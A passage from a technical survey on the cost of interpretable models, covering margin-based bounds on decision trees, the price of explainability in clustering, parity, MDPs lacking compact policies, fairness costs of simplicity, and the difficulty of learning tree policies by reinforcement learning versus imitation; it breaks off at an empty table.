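A stronger condition removes the dependence on the number of features. Suppose that some weighted sum of the features, with weights whose sizes add up to 1, is at least $m$ when the answer is yes and at most $-m$ when it is no. This $m$ is called the margin. If each feature is either −1 or 1, we can flip any feature with a negative weight so that all the weights count positively. On every example, the total weight of the features that give the right answer then exceeds that of the others by at least $m$, so it is at least $(1+m)/2$. Averaging over any distribution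 of examples shows that at least one feature is right with probability at least $(1+m)/2$, which is an edge of $m/2$. The three switches, each with weight $1/3$, have a margin of $1/3$ and so an edge of $1/6$. For features that can take any value between −1 and 1, thresholds give almost the same edge.

A margin of 0.2 thus gives the edge of 0.1 in the table above, and a limit of 196 questions for 1% error, regardless of the number of features. Moshkovitz and colleagues also use the edge to build a risk score, which adds a point for each condition a case meets and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The number of conditions grows like $(1/m^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Written as a tree, a risk score tests the same condition at every node on a level, so a list of 200 conditions can replace a tree with $2^{200}$ leaves.

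They measured margins on 13 real datasets, after removing examples that a linear model got wrong, and then compared their risk scores with standard decision trees on the full data. Six of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Examples removed | Margin | Questions in tree | Tree accuracy | Conditions in score | Score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 30% | 0.33 | 31 | 71% | 12 | 72% |
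| COMPAS rearrest | 35% | 0.20 | 68 | 67% | 8 | 66% |
| Mammograms | 21% | 0.14 | 27 | 79% | 2 | 77% |
| Mushrooms | 0% | 0.02 | 11 | 100% | 10 | 97% |
| Car evaluation | 4% | 0.003 | 59 | 97% | 9 | 77% |
| Spam | 6% | 0.000002 | 154 | 92% | 6 | 79% |

On the three datasets with the largest margins, a short score comes within two points of the tree or beats it. But those margins appear only after removing between a fifth and a third of the examples, so the proof doesn't apply to the full data. These are also noisy problems, where simple models tend to do well anyway. On cars and spam, where the margins are tiny, the short scores are 20 and 13 points worse.

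A large margin can guarantee that a small model exists, but good simple models can exist even when the margin is small. On a heart disease dataset with a margin of 0.0003, the risk score was right 82% of the time and the tree 76%. On a mushroom dataset, the general formula would allow a tree thousands of questions deep, but 11 questions in total were enough to get essentially every case right.

### Learning the tree from examples

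Bressan and colleagues address only which trees exist, not how many examples or how much computation it takes to find one. They also assume a target without noise, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small enough for a person to follow the tree.

Dziugaite and colleagues consider a learner that picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on $n$ training examples, choosing either from a full class of models or from only the readable ones. With high probability, its error exceeds that of the best model in that class by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{V/n}$ plus a small term for the level of confidence, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class.

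The readable class's VC dimension is no larger than the full class's, so this limit is never worse for the readable class. If $n$ is much larger than the VC dimension of the full class, both shortfalls are negligible, and choosing a readable model loses only the difference in accuracy between the best models in the two classes. A readable model can be noticeably more accurate only when there is less data than that. Even then it may not be, because a class with a large VC dimension may still be easy to learn from the inputs that actually occur.

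The restriction can also increase both the error of the best available model and the shortfall from it. When the full class contains a nearly perfect model, its shortfall may shrink like $V/n$, which is much faster than $\sqrt{V/n}$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a full class with a VC dimension of 100 would then have a shortfall of about 1%. A readable class with a VC dimension of 10 but no such model could have a shortfall of about 3%, in addition to the higher error of its best model.

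All of this assumes that someone decides which models are readable without looking at the training examples. An analyst who fits a tree, finds it confusing and asks for another breaks that assumption, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case open. They also treat readability as a yes-or-no judgement. Bressan and colleagues replace that judgement with a measure of complexity, so a user can choose how deep a tree to accept for a given accuracy.

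Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, give a more precise result for ordinary trees with at most $L$ leaves, and they allow noisy outcomes. Suppose the task is to predict a number from $d$ features, and a program finds the tree with the smallest squared error on $n$ examples. Its expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most a constant multiple of

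$$E_L + \frac{L \log(nd)}{n},$$

plus another small term for the level of confidence. Here $E_L$ is the excess error of the best tree with $L$ leaves, which is the price of limiting the tree to that size. The other term is the cost of learning from limited data. With eight leaves and 20 features, it falls from about 0.08 at 1,000 examples to about 0.001 at 100,000, before constants, while $E_L$ stays the same. For yes-or-no predictions the second term can shrink more slowly, like its square root, when many cases are close to a coin flip.

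They also estimate how quickly $E_L$ falls as the tree grows. For a reasonably smooth target where at most $s$ features matter in any one region, it falls at least as fast as $L^{-2/s}$, up to a constant. Halving this bound takes twice as many leaves when two features matter and 32 times as many when ten do. Different features can matter in different regions, since a tree can split on different features in each branch. Irrelevant features do little harm, because the total number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Small trees are therefore best suited to targets that depend on only a few features in each region.

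These results assume that a program can find the best-fitting tree, but the search may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example where the difficulty comes from requiring a readable form. The target is a rule with three alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache) or (age over 80 and dizziness)". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can reliably learn rules in this form. An efficient method does exist if the same rule can be written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are up to 64,000 such conditions. The readable rule is just as accurate, but the learner can efficiently find only the unreadable version.

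A trained network can sometimes make the search for a tree easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for networks that already compute a decision tree implicitly. The algorithm uses the structure of the network's weights to write out the tree.

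## Problems where the cost is provably above zero

For several kinds of problem, researchers have proved that every simple model does worse than the best unrestricted one. They know the size of this loss most precisely in clustering, where a program sorts data into groups without correct answers to learn from.

### Clustering with a tree

A shop can sort its customers into $k$ groups, or clusters, by giving each cluster a centre and trying to keep every customer close to the centre of their cluster. There are two standard ways to do this. In k-medians, the centre is the median of each feature, and the distance from a point $x$ to its centre $c$ is $\sum_i |x_i - c_i|$. k-means uses the average of each feature instead, and measures the squared distance $\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2$. Both methods look for the $k$ clusters that make the total over all points as small as possible.

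The borders between these clusters usually depend on all the features at once, which makes them hard to explain. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) instead required the clusters to come from an ordinary decision tree with $k$ leaves, one for each cluster. They studied the ratio of the best such tree's cost to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, on the worst possible dataset. This ratio is called the price of explainability, and a ratio of 1 means that the tree does as well as the best unrestricted clustering.

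Suppose the shop sells ten products. Ten light buyers have each bought one product, and no two of them bought the same one. Ten heavy buyers have each bought all but one product, and no two of them skipped the same one. Each customer has ten features, which are 1 for the products they bought and 0 for the rest. The best two clusters for k-medians are the light buyers, with "nothing" as their centre, and the heavy buyers, with "everything" as theirs. Each of the 20 customers differs from their centre in one product, so the total cost is 20.

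A tree with two leaves has only one question, such as "Has this customer bought tea?" That puts the light buyer who bought only tea with the heavy buyers, and the heavy buyer who bought everything except tea with the light buyers. These two customers each differ from the centre of their new cluster in nine products, so the total cost is 18 + 9 + 9 = 36, or 1.8 times the original. Half of that cost comes from these two of the twenty customers.

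With more products, the ratio approaches 2. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters under k-medians, the best tree's objective value is at most twice the optimum. For two clusters under k-means, they proved a limit of 4 times the optimum, and on some datasets even the best tree is close to 3 times the optimum.

### Why a rare bad cut costs so much

For more than two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues start from an ordinary clustering and its centres. At each node, their algorithm considers the cuts that separate at least two centres and picks the one that separates the fewest points from their own centre. It stops when every leaf holds one centre. They proved that the resulting tree raises the k-medians cost by at most a factor of order $k$.

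*SPEX* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) gives a short proof for a variant in which every cut must separate the two centres that are furthest apart, at distance $D$. The chance that a random cut falls between two points is proportional to the distance between them. A point at distance $r$ from its centre is therefore $r/D$ times as likely to be separated from it as the two far centres are to be separated from each other. So some cut between the far centres separates at most $(\text{sum of all } r)/D$ points from their centres. Each separated point adds at most $D$ to the cost, so the cut adds at most the sum of all $r$, which is the original cost of the points at that node. Each level of the tree thus adds at most the original cost, and a tree with $k$ leaves has at most $k-1$ levels of questions.

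Random cuts turn out to do much better than this. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, analysed the simplest version, which repeatedly picks a cut uniformly at random from all those that separate some of the remaining centres. They proved that the expected k-medians cost is at most

$$1 + H_{k-1}, \qquad H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{k-1}$$

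times the original. That is about 3.1 for 5 clusters and 6.2 for 100. At least one tree must do as well as the average, so the price can't be higher than this.

The formula comes from following a single point. Suppose there are five centres, with the point's own centre at distance 1 and the other four at distance 100, each along a different feature. The first random cut separates the point from its own centre with probability 1/401, but most likely it removes one of the far centres instead. The risk rises to 1/301 at the next cut because fewer far centres are left, and then to 1/201 and 1/101. Altogether, the point loses its own centre about 2% of the time, and its cost is then 100 instead of 1, so its expected cost is about 3.03. Multiplying each risk by 100 gives roughly 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to $H_4$.

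Several groups had proved the case where the centres lie along separate features. The hard part was showing that no other arrangement is worse, because in other arrangements one cut can remove several centres together, and a far centre can be more likely to survive than a near one.

### How close the bounds are

Some datasets force nearly this loss on every tree with one leaf per cluster. In an early example, the $k$ centres are random corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and each centre is surrounded by $d$ points that differ from it in one feature each. Without a tree, the cost is 1 per point, or $dk$ in total. A cut on any feature separates one point from each centre at that node, so each full level of the tree misplaces about $k$ points, each about $d/2$ from its new centre. The tree needs at least $\log_2 k$ levels, so the cost grows by a factor of about $\frac12\log_2 k$, or $0.72 \ln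 k$. Gupta and colleagues built a less symmetrical dataset that raises this factor to nearly $\ln k$ when $k$ is large. Since $H_{k-1}$ also grows like $\ln k$, the worst-case factor for k-medians is essentially settled.

A random tree can still have a high cost by chance. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a way to avoid the randomness, found by Algorithmist, Kulkarni's system of AI agents for designing algorithms with proofs. All thresholds between the same two neighbouring data values split the data identically, so only finitely many cuts matter, and a program can search the trees made from them for the one with the lowest cost. This takes polynomial time if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. When both can grow, Gupta and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cost below about $\frac12 \ln k$ times that of the best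 tree.

Under k-means a tree can do far worse, because distances are squared and a point that moves from distance 1 to distance 100 adds 10,000 to the total. Dasgupta and colleagues first proved that the tree's total is at most of order $k^2$ times that of the best clustering. Gupta and colleagues lowered this factor to order $k \ln\ln k$, and some datasets force a factor of order $k$. The extra $\ln\ln k$ is only about 1.5 for 100 clusters, but nobody has closed the gap. For objectives that use a higher power $p$ of the distance, Algorithmist proved a limit of order $k^{p-1}\log\log k$, so the more heavily a method weights distant points, the worse a tree can do. The k-means factor is smaller when the data has few features. With $d$ features it is at most about $k^{1-2/d}$ times some logarithms, so with two features only the logarithms remain.

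### The same data with other trees

These prices are for ordinary trees with exactly $k$ leaves. Limiting the tree's depth as well can make the price infinite. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with one point at the origin and $k-1$ others, each one unit away along its own feature. Giving every point its own cluster has a clustering cost of zero. Separating the origin from all the others takes a question about every feature, so the path to its leaf has $k-1$ questions. Any shallower tree puts at least two points in the same cluster, so its cost is above zero and the ratio of its cost to the best possible cost is infinite. With 100 clusters, a person might need to answer 99 questions to learn why a point is in its cluster. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites a later proof that there is no general way to make these trees shallower.

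*Explainable k-means: don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!* (Makarychev and Shan, 2022) shows that extra leaves help a great deal in theory. Allowing the tree $(1+\delta)k$ leaves, for example 110 leaves for 100 clusters, lowers its worst-case k-means error from about $k$ times the optimum to about $\log^2 k$ times, ignoring smaller factors. The comparison slightly favors the tree, which may use 110 clusters while the optimum is for only 100.

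Oblique trees, whose questions can combine several features, can match a k-means clustering with no loss. In the shop, the question "Has this customer bought more than five products?" separates light buyers from heavy ones perfectly. In general, whether a point is closer to one k-means centre or another depends only on a weighted sum of its features, because the squared terms cancel. A tree can therefore compare two centres at a time and eliminate one with each question, much as the maze tree chooses among corners. With ten clusters, each point takes nine questions, but the full tree can have 512 leaves, and every question may involve every feature. Argov and Wagner mention an oblique method that reproduces any k-means clustering exactly and suggest that the result is less explainable. That seems right for data with hundreds of features, though the question about five products is at least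 as clear as the one about tea.

### What trees lose on real data

The worst cases are artificial, and the measured price of explainability is often close to 1. In *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024) compared random cuts with cuts that their algorithm chose using each cluster's position and spread. All the prices below are for k-medians, where the limit is $1 + H_{k-1}$.

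| Dataset | Clusters | Limit | Random cuts | Chosen cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 5 | 3.08 | 1.425 | 1.022 |
| Artificial, 10 features | 10 | 3.83 | 1.967 | 1.000 |
| Wine | 3 | 2.50 | 1.042 | 1.003 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 2.00 | 1.062 | 0.985 |

The last ratio is below 1 because the clustering used for comparison was only an estimate of the best one, and the tree happened to do slightly better.

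Fleissner and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the price that depends on the data. For each pair of clusters, they find the feature with the largest distance between the two centres relative to the typical spread of the points. The smallest of these ratios over all pairs is $q$. With five equally common clusters and the constants in the theorem set to 1, the price is at most 1.10 when $q$ is 50, but the limit rises to 2.8 when $q$ is 20. Real clusters are rarely separated by 50 times their typical spread, so the theorem explains only part of why measured prices are so low. Even when clusters are well separated, the price can be high if many points lie far from their centres. In some of the datasets behind the worst-case bounds, the clusters are well separated and a tree can put almost every point in the right one, yet still have a price that grows with $\log k$.

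Results are much worse for images and text. Argov and Wagner measured how well clusters agree with known categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They first used spectral clustering, which groups points by following links between near neighbours, then fitted a tree with one leaf per cluster.

| Dataset | Clusters | Features | Spectral clustering | Tree |
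|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Dry beans | 7 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 512 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 512 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 768 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

A better tree might exist in each case, so these drops may overstate the true loss. But doubling the number of leaves hardly helped. With twice as many leaves, the best score from any of the tested methods was 0.32 on the photographs, 0.22 on the digits and 0.10 on the newsgroup posts. The features in the last three rows are outputs of neural networks, and a question like "Is feature 212 above 0.03?" means nothing to a reader. On these datasets, the tree therefore loses most of the agreement and still isn't readable.

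### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a target that small ordinary trees can't represent. A lamp with $n$ switches computes parity if it is on exactly when an odd number of the switches are on. Suppose a path through the tree skips one switch. The inputs that follow this path come in pairs that differ only in that switch, and the lamp is on for exactly one input in each pair. The leaf gives both inputs the same answer, so it is wrong for exactly half the inputs that reach it. A perfect tree must therefore test all $n$ switches on every path, which requires a depth of $n$ and $2^n$ leaves.

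Accepting some errors does not make the tree much smaller, because only leaves reached after testing every switch do better than guessing. With 20 switches, if every combination of positions is equally likely, a tree that is right 75% of the time still needs more than half a million leaves.

An oblique tree does this easily. The number of switches that are on is their sum, so the tree can test that number and find it by binary search. For 20 switches, a tree of depth 5 with 21 leaves is always right, and anyone willing to count can follow it. The huge loss comes from allowing only one switch per question.

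### Decision problems with no compact policy

Changing the type of model doesn't always help. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) studies MDPs that have short rules but, under a widely believed assumption, no short good policies. Each state consists of $n$ yes-or-no variables. The next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the current variables, and the reward is a weighted sum of the variables. A short list of rules therefore describes the whole problem, even though it has $2^n$ states.

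Their construction uses a game in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time and can choose its challenges at random. The prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but will almost certainly fail if the statement is false, whatever it replies. Earlier work had proved that such a game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

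Allender and colleagues turn this game into an MDP:

1. The state is everything in the verifier's memory.
2. The action is the next bit of the prover's reply.
3. The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts at the end and 0 otherwise.

An optimal policy is then a perfect prover. If a small circuit, meaning a network of relatively few logical operations, could play this role reasonably well, we could join it to the verifier, play the game many times and check whether the verifier ever accepts. The combination would be a small circuit that solves the original problem. But computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE have no small circuits. If they are right, there are some of these MDPs in which no small circuit earns even a modest fraction of the best possible reward. More precisely, for any two polynomials $p$ and $q$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which no circuit of size $p(n)$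 earns more than $1/q(n)$ of the optimum.

This result is stronger than showing that good policies are hard to find, because it means no small circuit can represent one. By contrast, if a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, a short solution always exists, namely the list of colours, even if finding it takes very long. The result covers small trees, oblique trees and neural networks of moderate size, since all of them can be written as small circuits.

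It also means that a readable policy need not be worse than a black box on these problems, and both may fall far short of the optimum. The price of interpretability is high only because its definition compares the readable policy with every possible policy, including ones too large to store.

Mazes also have short descriptions and enormous numbers of states, but by the maze theorem they have compact optimal policies as long as they have few dimensions. In the MDPs of Allender and colleagues, the number of variables grows with the size of the problem.

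A low-dimensional state doesn't guarantee that a small tree can match the optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs an MDP in which the state is a single number and, for each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current one with at most three pieces. The number of pieces in the optimal policy still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and a tree needs at least one leaf for each piece. Each step roughly shifts the binary digits of the state by one place, so digits far behind the point eventually matter. By contrast, two agents that start side by side in a maze and make the same moves through open space stay side by side.

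*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) proves a similar gap for a broad class of MDPs. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can be small and still compute the rules and rewards, but they need exponential size to compute the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after each action. This is weaker evidence about policies, because a policy only has to pick the best action and doesn't have to compute the value of each one.

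### A cost in fairness as well as accuracy

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that a model's simplicity can itself be unfair, even though people often want simple models in the hope of checking them for unfairness. They consider a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and admits the top ones. Each applicant has several yes-or-no features and belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A function $f$ gives the applicant's true value, which depends on the features but not on the group.

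In their definition, a simple function sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average value of $f$. Each cell must fix some of the features and leave the others free, and at least one cell must mix applicants with different values of $f$. An ordinary decision tree of any size fits this definition if it puts applicants with different values of $f$ in the same cell.

They make two main assumptions:

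- **Disadvantage.** The higher the value of a set of features, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it.
- **Genericity.** Different sets of features have different values, and no two different groupings of applicants have the same average by coincidence. The only exception is two applicants who differ in nothing but their group.

They then prove that every simple function can be improved on. For each one, some other ranking does at least as well at every admission rate, on both the average value of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group, and does strictly better on both at some rate.

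We can show how this works by putting numbers into their example. Half the applicants are advantaged, and 90% of them have good grades and 80% have a strong essay, independently of each other. In the disadvantaged group the figures are 10% and about 20%. Applicants with both have a value of 1, and everyone else has a value close to 0. If the college admits a tenth of all applicants by grades alone, choosing at random among those with good grades, the average value is 0.74 and 10% of those admitted are disadvantaged. If it instead first admits the disadvantaged applicants with both, who make up 1% of all applicants, and fills the remaining places as before, the average rises to 0.76 and the disadvantaged share to 17%.

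The better ranking uses group membership and puts disadvantaged applicants ahead of equally strong advantaged ones. Ranking everyone by true value alone can instead lower the disadvantaged share of those admitted. If the college admitted 37% of applicants, this ranking would take exactly those with both good grades and a strong essay, and fewer than 3% of them would be disadvantaged, compared with 10% under the grades-only rule. So the theorem shows that some more complex model is both more accurate and fairer than the simple one, not that more accurate models are fairer in general.

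In a second theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a rule that ignores group membership creates an incentive to use it whenever the rule mixes applicants of different value. An applicant's group adds no information if the college sees both grades and essays, but it does if the college sees only grades, because 80% of advantaged applicants with good grades also have a strong essay, compared with 20% of disadvantaged ones. If such a college cared only about average value, it would admit nobody from the disadvantaged group until it had admitted 45% of all applicants.

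The result depends heavily on the genericity assumption, which excludes cases where the essay has no effect on an applicant's value and leaving it out would do no harm. The assumption also excludes the situation in the maze theorem, where a simple model is exactly right because many different states call for the same action. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that exact coincidences are rare in real data, which is plausible, but near-coincidences may be common, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement. The theorem also assumes that the college knows $f$ exactly, so it doesn't account for the advantage that simple models can have when data are scarce.

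## Why the simple model can exist and still not be found

Even when a small tree performs as well as any other model, a learning program may not find it. Mansour and colleagues could build their maze trees because they had a complete map, which a program that learns by trial and error doesn't have. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) showed that such programs usually miss the best tree, even in a maze with only four cells.

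### A maze with four cells

The maze has two rows and two columns, with the goal in the lower right cell. Both coordinates run from 0 to 2, so $x$ is 0.5 in the left column and 1.5 in the right. The agent is equally likely to start in any cell and can move up, down, left or right, though a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so an agent that starts at the goal earns $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$.

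A tree with a single question is optimal. It goes right if $x \le 1$ and down otherwise. It averages 99.0 over the four starting cells, the most any policy can earn. A tree with no questions, such as "always go right", reaches the goal from only two of the four cells and averages about 49.8. Because Kohler and colleagues knew the best tree in advance, they could count how often a learning program found it.

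### Questions as actions

The programs use reinforcement learning: they try actions, record the rewards and gradually favour the actions that earned more. This suits neural networks, because training can change a network's weights a little at a time, but a tree changes abruptly when a question about $x$ becomes a question about $y$. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, avoided this problem by turning the questions into actions.

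In an iterative bounding MDP, the agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. Before it asks anything, the bounds show only that $x$ and $y$ are somewhere between 0 and 2. It can either make an ordinary move or ask a question such as "Is $x \le 1$?", which leaves it in place but tightens the bounds. From the upper left cell, the one-question tree works like this:

1. The agent asks whether $x \le 1$. The answer is yes, so the bounds on $x$ become 0 and 1.
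2. It goes right, and the bounds return to their widest values.
3. It asks the same question again. The answer is now no, so the bounds become 1 and 2.
4. It goes down and reaches the goal.

To extract the tree, we look up the policy's action at the widest bounds. If the action is a question, we put it at the top of the tree and repeat the process with the bounds that follow from each answer. If the action is a move, it becomes a leaf. The tree matches the policy exactly, so a designer can train a neural network and then replace it with the tree.

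Each question also earns a fixed reward or penalty, which controls how large a tree the agent builds. Topin and colleagues used a small penalty. In the four-cell maze, a question takes up a whole step in which an agent at the goal could have earned 1, so Kohler and colleagues had to pay the agent a bonus for asking. The table shows roughly what four policies earn:

| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 |
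|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Ask whether $x \le 1$ before each move | 48.8 | 73.9 |
| Keep asking and never move | 0 | 50 |
| Flip a coin between right and down | 98 | 98 |

Without a bonus, the one-question tree earns slightly less than always going right, even though it reaches the goal from every cell. It is the best tree when the bonus is roughly between 0 and 1. (Topin and colleagues avoid this complication by discounting questions separately from moves.)

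### Acting on partial information

The policy has to choose its action from the bounds alone, because if it could also use the agent's true position, it would choose the best move without making any queries, and there would be no tree to extract. But without the position, all four cells look the same at the start of every turn.

A problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is a partially observable MDP. An agent can often make up for missing information by remembering what it saw earlier, but here a policy with memory would no longer correspond to a tree. The policy must give one fixed action for each set of bounds, so it can't be random either. Kohler and colleagues note that finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, even when all the rules of the problem are known. The four-cell maze has six actions (four moves and two questions) and nine possible sets of bounds,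 so there are about ten million policies. A computer could check them all, but the number grows exponentially with the number of sets of bounds.

The missing information also misleads the learner. With a bonus of 0.5, going down at every step from the upper right cell earns 99, while the one-question tree earns 74. From the upper left cell, going down at every step earns nothing. The bounds are the same in both cells, so the learner can only average the two results. The correct average depends on how often the agent will be in each cell, which depends on the policy, and the policy is still changing. Changing the action for one set of bounds can therefore change the value of all the others.

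Another difficulty is that flipping a coin gets the agent to the goal fairly quickly without any questions, as the last row of the table shows. A search among random policies may therefore lead away from the tree.

### Ten thousand runs per method

Kohler and colleagues chose 100 bonuses between 0 and 1 and trained each method 100 times at each bonus. They tested three standard methods. Q-learning estimates the total future reward for each action at each set of bounds, Sarsa is closely related to it, and policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly. They also tested a variant of each that can use the agent's true position during training but not afterwards, an idea Topin and colleagues had used to train their trees.

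The most common result was a tree with no questions, which Q-learning produced in almost all of its 100 runs at a bonus of 0.5. The variants of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-question tree more often than the standard versions, but no method found it reliably. When the bonus was negative or above 1, the best policy was to repeat one action forever, and the methods found it consistently.

Kohler and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how much of the difficulty came from hiding the position. They fixed the bonus at 0.5 and tried hundreds of combinations of training settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each. With the position hidden, Q-learning reached the one-question tree 3% of the time. In the ordinary maze, where it could see the position, it reached an optimal policy 50% of the time. It did equally well when it could both see the position and ask questions, so the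 extra actions did not make the problem hard.

These percentages depend heavily on the settings included in the test. With ordinary settings, Q-learning consistently solves the plain four-cell maze, so 50% is far from the best it can do. With their best settings, the variants of Q-learning and Sarsa also found the one-question tree in all ten runs. They can therefore learn the tree, but finding those settings meant searching 768 combinations for each variant. On a larger problem, a researcher could test every tree the algorithms produced and keep the best, but would not know whether a better one existed.

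Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce one of the original successes on CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. Topin and colleagues had reported average scores between 198.7 and 200 for trees of depth 2. In the replication, the best version of that approach averaged 139. Its best single tree scored 175, but the most common trees only repeated one action and scored about 10. By comparison, a typical tree trained to imitate a neural network scored 185. The original paper leaves out some details, including how it limited tree depth, so the replication may not have matched the original method, but a method that depends this much on unreported details is hard to rely on.

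### Why classification is easier

The same approach works well for classifying examples. Kohler and colleagues used four points, labeled red or green, that a single question can separate. All three standard methods consistently found the best tree.

In this version of classification, the next point is random, whatever answer the agent gave to the last one. The share of reds among the points that fit a given set of bounds therefore never changes, and the bounds contain everything the learner needs to estimate the value of an action. In the maze, by contrast, the agent's moves determine which cells it visits. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) had already used this difference to turn the search for a classification tree into an ordinary MDP.

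The 2026 paper concludes that trying to overcome partial observability looks like a bad research direction, and recommends imitation learning or trees whose shape the designer fixes in advance. Training then only has to choose the questions and the actions. One common method starts with "soft" questions that blend several features and send each case partly down both branches, so that small adjustments have small effects. It ends by replacing each soft question with an ordinary one, which can make the policy worse. The designer also has to guess a suitable shape. Vos and Verwer tried a method of this type on their 13 environments and left it out of their results because it did no better than acting at random.

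The advice is sensible for someone who needs a working tree now, but the evidence against learning trees directly comes from one tiny maze and one balancing task. The ten successes out of ten suggest that the problem is hard to solve reliably, but they don't show that it is hopeless.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids the difficulty because the expert, usually a neural network, can see the whole state while it learns. The tree then only has to predict the expert's actions, which is a classification task. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, is the best-known version for trees. It works in rounds:

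1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Look up what the expert would do in those states.
3. Fit a tree to all the examples so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost more.
4. Run the new tree, which may visit different states, and repeat.

The weights come from the expert's estimates of how much each action is worth. An earlier method, DAGGER, used the same rounds without the weights and produced much larger trees.

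The tree that copies the expert most closely isn't always the one that earns the most reward. In the four-cell maze, every action is equally good at the goal, because the agent stays there whatever it does. Suppose the expert goes right in both left-hand cells, down in the upper right cell and left at the goal. The expert uses three actions, but a tree with one question can give only two, so it has to disagree with the expert somewhere. "Right if $x \le 1$, otherwise down" disagrees only at the goal, where the action makes no difference. "Right if $x \le 1$, otherwise left" disagrees only in the upper right cell, so the agent goes back and forth between the two upper cells forever. If the examples come mostly from an agent waiting at the goal, the second tree copies the expert more closely.

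Kohler and colleagues found that imitation produced an optimal tree less often when the expert always broke ties between equally good actions by choosing the first one on its list, which usually meant going left at the goal. When the expert broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found an optimal tree.

Topin and colleagues built a larger example, in which an agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit. The other two have potholes that subtract 5 each. An expert that knows its exact position can swerve between the lanes and earn close to 50. A small tree can't store all the swerves, and if it stayed in lane two, it would hit about 17 potholes and end up below zero. Staying in the first lane earns 45, and a tree needs no tests to do it. Direct training found this policy when the depth limit was too low for swerving, while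 VIPER still trained trees to copy the expert, and they hit potholes.

Copying an expert's behavior can also make a tree larger than necessary. In a task about making an item from up to six other items, VIPER and direct training reached about the same reward, but VIPER's trees had an average depth of around 6, compared with around 4 for the directly trained trees.

Imitation can reach optimal performance in theory, but only if the tree can represent the expert's policy. A bigger tree therefore helps, though it is somewhat harder to read. The theory doesn't establish how well trees trained by imitation perform in games and robot simulations.

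### Searching with a known model

Mansour and colleagues plan every route from the full map, so their maze construction needs neither exploration nor an expert. They also don't look for the smallest optimal tree, which makes their task much easier.

Vos and Verwer do look for the best tree of a given size, and they also need a full description of the problem, with every state, transition probability and reward. Their method gives the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The main variable $x_{s,a}$ is the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying each $x_{s,a}$ by its reward and adding up the results gives the total reward. For every state $s$, the agent must leave as often as it starts there or arrives:

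$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a},$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, $P(s \mid s',a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s'$ to $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Other variables, which can only be 0 or 1, select a question for each node and an action for each leaf. A final constraint sets $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree gives action $a$ in state $s$.

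The solver tracks the best tree it has found and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could get. When the best tree's reward equals that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. VIPER can't prove this, even when it finds the best tree. The table compares trees of depth 3 on five of the environments, using the scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the unrestricted optimum.

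| Environment | States | VIPER | Direct search | Time to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
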